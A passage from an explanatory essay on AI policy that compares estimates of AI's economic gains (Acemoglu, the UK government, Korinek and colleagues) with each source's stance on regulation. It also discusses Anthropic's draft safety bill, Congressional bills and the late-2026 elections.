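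Unleash Prosperity, a free-market group, made the argument from growth more directly in its June 2026 report "Boomsday Not Doomsday". *AI could unleash ‘single greatest productivity revolution’ if Washington avoids overreach* (Compton, 2026) describes the report as a reply to fears of disaster. The group argues that AI could ease housing costs, boost productivity and move workers into higher-value roles. Its co-founder Stephen Moore calls AI the "single greatest productivity revolution" in American history. To fit that description, AI would have to raise American productivity growth by more than the 0.8 percentage points a year that came with computers and the internet. Several serious estimates are in that range, but they are forecasts of AI's total effect and don't measure how much of it "overreach" would take away.

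The report is advocacy published six months after Trump's order, so it cannot have caused the order, but it could still influence what Congress does next. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, reports that groups funded by the AI industry did badly in the campaign and groups that support safety rules did well. It also found little sign that AI decided the result outside some local races, so the vote doesn't show how voters judged AI's economic value.

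In September 2025, members of the outgoing Congress introduced two very different bills. One, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in government testing before deploying them. The other, from Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules for two years at a time, much like the British Growth Lab. Any bill that has not become law by early January lapses.

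### Whether large estimates go with light rules

If belief in a large economic gain from AI led people to oppose safety rules, those with the highest estimates should want the lightest rules. The table compares some of the estimates with the positions on those rules of the people or organisations that produced them. The estimates measure different things, so their order is only rough.

| Who | Estimated gain from AI | Position on rules |
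|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% of TFP in ten years | Rejects the idea that AI's gains make regulation unnecessary |
| Productivity Commission | 2.3% of TFP in ten years | AI-specific law only as a last resort |
| UK government | £55–140 billion in 2030 | Trials with relaxed rules and no general AI law |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Up to £400 billion a year after ten years | New legal duties for developers |
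| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% of TFP in ten years | Stronger competition policy |
| Anthropic, as publisher of Korinek and colleagues | 1.6% to 32.4% of GDP by 2030 | Drafted a national AI safety law |

Acemoglu's estimate of AI's value is low and he supports regulation, but he doesn't argue that rules are acceptable because there is little value to lose. In *Don't believe the AI hype* (Oman Observer, 2024), he argues that much of AI's potential could be lost if governments let the technology industry set the agenda. He would prefer companies to create new tasks for workers rather than concentrate on automation and advertising. On this view, regulation could make AI more valuable, and a higher estimate of AI's potential would not be a reason to drop regulation.

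Anthropic is the clearest exception to the pattern. In September 2026 it published the model by Korinek and colleagues, which produced the highest figure in the table. A month later its draft of an AI safety law became public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and the law would override some state rules. Even so, it would impose duties that do not exist nationally today.

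Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. A national law that it helped to write might suit it better than 50 state laws, and smaller competitors might find it harder to afford compliance. The estimate is also a set of scenarios by economists, not the company's official forecast. But a company that wanted to use a large estimate to argue against all regulation would have been unlikely to draft a law for its own industry.

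The same company welcomed Britain's AI Growth Lab, and its head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, was "really encouraged" that the government wanted to create space for experiments. Supporting both is consistent, because letting a hospital try AI on scans under supervision has little to do with making developers test whether their models can help someone attack a power grid. Someone who expects large gains from ordinary uses and severe harm from a few models can reasonably want looser rules for those uses and stricter rules for those models.

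These cases are too few and too varied to measure a correlation. The two British rows are the closest to a fair comparison, because the government and the committee started from the same OECD range and looked at the same country. Both accepted that trust matters for adoption, but they disagreed about whether voluntary testing was enough to earn it and how American companies would respond if testing became compulsory.
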